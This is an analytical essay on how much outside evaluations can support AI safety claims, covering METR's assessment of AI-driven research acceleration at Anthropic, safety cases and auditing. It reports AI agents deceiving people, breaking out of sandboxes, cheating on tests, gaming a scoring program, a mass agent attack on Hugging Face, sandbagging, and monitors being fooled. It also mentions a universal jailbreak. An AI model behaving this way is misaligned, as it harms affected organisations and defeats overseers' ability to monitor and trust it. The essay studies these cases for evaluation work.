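All four kinds of evidence came from Anthropic, which gave METR exceptional access. METR's description, quoted by thezvi, includes scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, headcount, internal documents and spending on AI agents. But Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it considered the information too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believes these two know more than anyone else about measuring this acceleration.

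That help probably made the assessment much better, but a mistake in how those two people understood the data could have affected both Anthropic's estimate and METR's. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is weak confirmation because he and METR looked at the same records.

METR's expectations count for more, because a team that expected a small effect is less likely to have read a large one into ambiguous data. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to get harder and progress depends on computing power. thezvi adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, so it isn't confident that its current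 view is final.

Readers mostly can't see how METR weighed each source. In the opening note of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index takes up much of the public report, but it may not have been what persuaded METR. thezvi infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case it wasn't allowed to make. That may be right, but readers can't check whether the redacted evidence was independent of the index or consisted of other measurements with the same weaknesses.

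The Indian Express reports that the newest results came from three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. If Anthropic releases these models, outsiders can test them with their own software and check whether their scores agree with the index. These tests would provide evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's scoring, though they wouldn't show what caused the acceleration.

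### The warning threshold

On the same day, METR published a companion review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Much of the disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had also become less confident that the speedup was below two, because its most concrete tests were getting too easy to measure further improvement. The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*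 (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible.

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

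METR calculated the 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, so it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's estimate. It does show how close the two sides were. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is anything like METR's range of 1.3 to 3, there is close to a 50% chance that the true number is above two. Anthropic's public wording was compatible with that estimate but didn't indicate how close it was to two. An estimate this close is enough to support METR's claim that the models had *plausibly* crossed the threshold, which needs much less evidence than a claim that they had.

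METR's doubling also doesn't prove that Anthropic had passed its own factor of two. Anthropic compared its research as of the summer with the same research done without AI. METR compared October 2026 with an earlier period when staff already had some help from AI, and its figure includes improvements that AI didn't cause. If 80% of a doubling comes from AI, then on the simplest calculation AI accounts for an increase from 1 to 1.8 relative to the earlier period. Counting the help staff already had then would raise that figure, perhaps above two.

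thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra's reading of METR's report and of Anthropic's safety policy, which is that Anthropic seems to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She based her reading on METR's assessment, so her opinion doesn't add a separate measurement either. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against the policy. If that analysis uses the same index and the same staff estimates, its agreement with METR will mostly confirm that both did the calculation correctly.

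## How far can such evidence support a claim of safety?

METR had enough evidence to say that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but not that they definitely had. Outside evaluators often have to decide how strong a claim their evidence supports, because claims about safety need very different amounts of evidence. An evaluator needs only one transcript to show that a model can write a working exploit, but to show that the model is safe to release, they need to know about its abilities, its safeguards, the people who might attack it, and what will change over the next few months.

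### Five kinds of claim

The table ranks five kinds of claim by how much evidence they usually need. The examples about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, come from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Those about Claude Opus 5.5 come from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). The forecast in the last row is METR's, from November 2025.

| Claim | Example | Weakest premise |
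|---|---|---|
| A behaviour exists | AISI got round GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work | Whoever marked the answers recognised real harm |
| One system is worse than another on a stated test | Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as agents | The test was equally fair to every model |
| A capability is absent | Opus 5.5 lacks the abilities Anthropic associates with making novel chemical or biological weapons | The testers saw the best the model can do |
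| A safeguard holds against stated attackers | GPT-5.5's final safeguards block every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak | Real attackers won't find new methods |
| A deployment is safe for a period | OpenAI's models won't reach the level needed for two kinds of catastrophe within about six months | Nothing unexpected speeds up progress |

AISI needed only one successful attack to show that GPT-5.5's safeguards had a flaw, and it found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't run the tests it needed to verify the final version.

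Suppose the fix had blocked only that one method, and a team like AISI's would need six hours on average to find another. If the team is equally likely to succeed at any moment, it has a 37% chance of finding nothing in six hours, but only a 2% chance of finding nothing in 24 hours, or three working days. Three days of failed attempts would therefore have been good evidence that the fix had strengthened the safeguards against that team, but weaker evidence that it had strengthened them against a better one.

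Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one, because some errors affect both equally. If a grader misses a tenth of each model's refusals, the ranking stays the same. However, Anthropic ran its comparison without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so its ranking of the models may not hold for the finished products.

Anthropic also compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to argue that Opus 5.5 lacks a dangerous ability. It found only modest differences between the two, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had taken as evidence that Mythos 5.1 lacked the ability. This argument is reasonable, but if Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.1, it has probably underestimated Opus 5.5 too.

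### Safety cases

In a *safety case*, a developer sets out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the safety case when they start developing the system and update it until they retire the system. If an AI company writes a safety case only for a model's release, it doesn't cover the months when the company's own staff were already using the model.

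One common way to write a safety case is Claims Arguments Evidence. The writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. For example, "the model can't help attackers" might become "the model scored below a beginner on this set of hacking problems". The writer also lists *defeaters*, reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can then say which step is wrong.

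*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simple case that a model of its time lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. The paper offers this only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be good enough.

### An argument from lack of ability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. In its main example, a developer wants to show that a model can't make a person without technical skills as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the model on *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

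A low score supports the conclusion only if several other things are true.

| Premise | Suggested evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer considered the right kinds of attack | Advice from outside experts and government | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Somebody will notice new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring after release, and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm comes too quickly, or the company doesn't want to withdraw a product |
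| The challenges resemble real attacks | Experiments and expert opinion | Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly on |
| The pass mark is right | Scores of real beginners and apprentices | Volunteers are less motivated than criminals |
| The testers used the model in the right ways | Tests of the model alone and with people | A skilled attacker builds a better agent |
| The testers drew out its full ability | Repeated work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Attackers have better methods or training data |
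| The model didn't underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning; checking for sudden jumps between models | Fine-tuning doesn't bring out the hidden ability |

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ways of causing harm. If a model can't help a beginner with a basic attack, they argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous in some other way. But what is easy for people isn't always easy for AI models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents that could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. The agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or stealth. A model could therefore fail a test that beginners pass and still be useful to an expert.

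The template also includes, without evidence, three claims that a list is complete. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack, which is true by definition. Another is that a model scores below its real ability only because of poor elicitation or sandbagging. This can also be true by definition, if "poor elicitation" includes every accidental cause, but then the developer has to rule out every such cause.

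The remaining assumption is that the challenges are a good substitute for real attacks if the tasks and pass mark are right. This is much more doubtful, because the pass mark measures only how skilled one person becomes. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also make attacks larger or more frequent, and that they haven't addressed AI systems acting on their own. A thousand mediocre agents working together could do more damage than one apprentice, even if each agent would fail the challenges.

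Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest that future versions could use probabilities. If a developer has 5% doubt about each of the seven premises in the table, the chance that at least one is false is at most 35%, however the premises are related. It is about 30% if they are independent, and could be as low as 5% if they would all fail together. A shared failure is less damaging here than when several tests support the same claim, because one false premise is enough to break the argument. The model may be harmless even if a premise is false, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is.

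The leading models are now too capable for this cyber argument to apply to them. Transformer reports that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI therefore relied on refusals for ordinary users and gave wider access only to people it had vetted. Goemans and colleagues would call this a *control* argument, in which safeguards stop the model from causing harm it could otherwise cause.

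METR made a more recent argument from lack of ability in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which concluded that agents inside AI companies couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. METR had found that a person acting in place of an AI model could disable or fool some of Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored this person's notes, it would have caught the person almost immediately. The best models had to write down their reasoning to do difficult tasks, so METR thought they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors without being noticed. This argument was fairly strong for the models of early 2026, but it gets weaker as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

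### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

Running a system for a long time can't replace these arguments when a failure must be extremely rare. Two papers from 1993 explain why: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Aircraft designers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

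Littlewood and Strigini make the same point in terms of what a clean record predicts. If an evaluator starts with no idea how often a system fails and sees no failures for a time t₀, the chance of no failure during a further time t is about

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a year without a failure therefore has about an even chance of surviving another year. If people have used an AI model for six weeks without a catastrophe, the formula gives only a 19% chance of avoiding one for the next 26 weeks. This is far too pessimistic for most real systems, because we usually have other reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely. But then most of our confidence comes from those reasons, not from the six weeks of use.

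A company with millions of users can collect the equivalent of thousands of years of use in a day. That record is good evidence about everyday errors that occur independently in separate conversations, but poor evidence about a failure that all copies would have at once, such as misbehaviour that begins when the model gets access to a particular system. An update also makes the old record less relevant.

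Littlewood and Strigini also considered how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, reliability calculated from that of a system's parts, and evidence of good engineering practice. Combining these sources raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not to one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of using separately written programs (design diversity) and assuming that they fail independently, because nobody could test that assumption well enough to rely on it at such low failure rates.

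These sources are often weaker for a large language model. A new model differs from the old one in more than the faults that were fixed, and nobody can calculate its reliability from that of its layers. Developers can reason more confidently about the system around the model. If a person must approve every payment, the model no longer has to be extremely reliable with payments, though the person has to notice mistakes. Such a design can reduce how much depends on the model, but it doesn't prove that the whole system is extremely reliable.

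### Check the claims, or produce the evidence?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, much as financial auditors check accounts. The auditors would see confidential information and look at the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

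Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 was the highest level achieved in practice in January 2026, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That level requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company's risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result.

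The levels would help readers, who now have to work out for themselves how much an evaluator took on trust. METR's arrangement at Anthropic since October 2026 seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, because METR can question staff and search internal tools. But the level also depends on what METR uses this access to check.

Cotra argued in September that talk of verification puts "the cart before the horse", at least for the risk of losing control of AI. She thinks companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a test for this may only show that the model learned in training to do well on that test.

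She therefore wants evaluators to produce evidence first, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, as scientists do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* follows this approach. It starts with questions the public needs answered, such as whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm, and then proposes how to investigate them.

In its system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it uses the same expanded biological safeguards as it does for an earlier model, which an auditor with access to the servers could check. Anthropic also says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". Without a number or a list of observations that would show the risk to be higher, an auditor can criticise the reasoning but can't do much to verify the conclusion.

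Cotra's objection is therefore strongest for loss of control. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check for theft, misuse and other problems, about which companies can make more specific claims. The two positions also overlap, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just accepting the company's, which would often mean producing new evidence. Three METR staff contributed to their paper, though it says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

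Brundage and colleagues disagree with Cotra about how far readers should rely on an expert. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many details have to stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Cotra's evidence transparency would leave much more of the judgement to readers.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research partly supports both positions. Anthropic had made an unusually precise claim, that the speed-up was less than a factor of two, but even with exceptional access METR couldn't cleanly confirm or refute it. This suggests that Cotra is right about the state of the science. But the precise claim gave METR something definite to investigate. Companies should probably be asked for precise claims about loss of control now, even though evaluators may not be able to verify them yet.

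### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on 22 September. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

METR had access to the model through an interface for ten business days, half the period that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. Such a short period is fairly typical, as Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR tested the model on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

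These tests help answer METR's question about the future more than its question about the past. If a model does badly on research tasks, it probably won't transform research. But Anthropic's staff might already have been working much faster with other models, including ones METR wasn't testing. To find out, METR would need evidence about the company's work as well as about Opus 5.5.

Anthropic concluded that its own measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and it describes external testing as consistent with this. But the same test results might also be consistent with a speed-up slightly above twofold. METR states that it didn't try to verify Anthropic's compliance with any specific threshold in its policies. The decision that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold was therefore Anthropic's, and METR didn't certify it.

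METR also didn't assess the model's alignment, which a reader could easily miss in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic mentions that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model, and in the next sentence says that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on the main alignment test, which was Anthropic's own.

METR called its evaluation preliminary. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. That approval gives some protection against misleading edits, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

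Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This doesn't necessarily contradict the September result. thezvi says the estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is compatible with a figure close to two. The November study also covered the whole company in October and used results from stronger, unreleased models. Even if Opus 5.5 hadn't dramatically accelerated research, one of those models might have.

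The two results show how quickly a conclusion about a company can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. For Opus 5.5, one sensible condition would be that Anthropic's researchers aren't using a substantially better model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident. If progress continues at this rate, a finding with that condition might be valid for only a few months.

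### What evaluators foresaw before the summer of 2026

The summer's incidents offer a rare chance to compare outside evaluators' conclusions with what happened later. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test.

METR had anticipated the kind of behaviour involved. In its report on March to June, it said that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions, sometimes egregiously, to complete a task or appear to. Its examples of going beyond instructions include breaking out of a *sandbox* (an isolated environment for running software) and using security flaws to reach the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's June tests was another early sign of such behaviour.

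METR's account of the agents' motives also fits the attack fairly well. Before July, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In the attack, too, the agents seemed mainly interested in the test's scoring program. In September, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for very long-term goals. But a company whose systems have been broken into may not be much reassured that the agents only wanted a better test score.

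METR was less specific about where the harm would occur and how many agents would be involved. The main conclusion of its Frontier Risk Report was about rogue deployments inside AI companies, but in July the victim was another company. METR's main findings before July didn't warn that hundreds of agents might attack an outside organisation. Tests of one agent may not reveal how a large group will behave. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less certain as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many agents.

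A January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates* argues that AI models can be dangerous before their public release and that testing them just before release isn't an adequate way to manage the risk. The Hugging Face attack came from a company's own test, so even perfect safeguards for customers wouldn't have prevented it.

The attack shows that agents could act together on a large scale, but it isn't a good test of METR's forecast that rogue deployments would soon become harder to shut down. METR hadn't given a probability or a date for the forecast, and a large attack isn't necessarily hard to stop.

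This one attack does not show that evaluators are good at predicting incidents, because someone who knows what happened can search years of warnings for one that fits. A vague warning that came true is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose a well-informed evaluator had a 90% chance of warning that agents would break rules, and someone who worries about everything had an 80% chance. If the warning comes true, it barely helps us tell the two apart. Now suppose the well-informed evaluator had a 20% chance of predicting an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company, and the worrier had a 1% chance. A correct prediction would multiply the odds that we were listening to the well-informed evaluator by 20.

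The public record is also incomplete. A company may have prevented an incident because an evaluator warned it in private, and some incidents may never have come to light. METR's list includes an October 2026 post about AI systems that cover up their misbehaviour. To measure how well evaluators can predict such events, researchers would need forecasts with dates and probabilities, written in advance, including all those that proved wrong.
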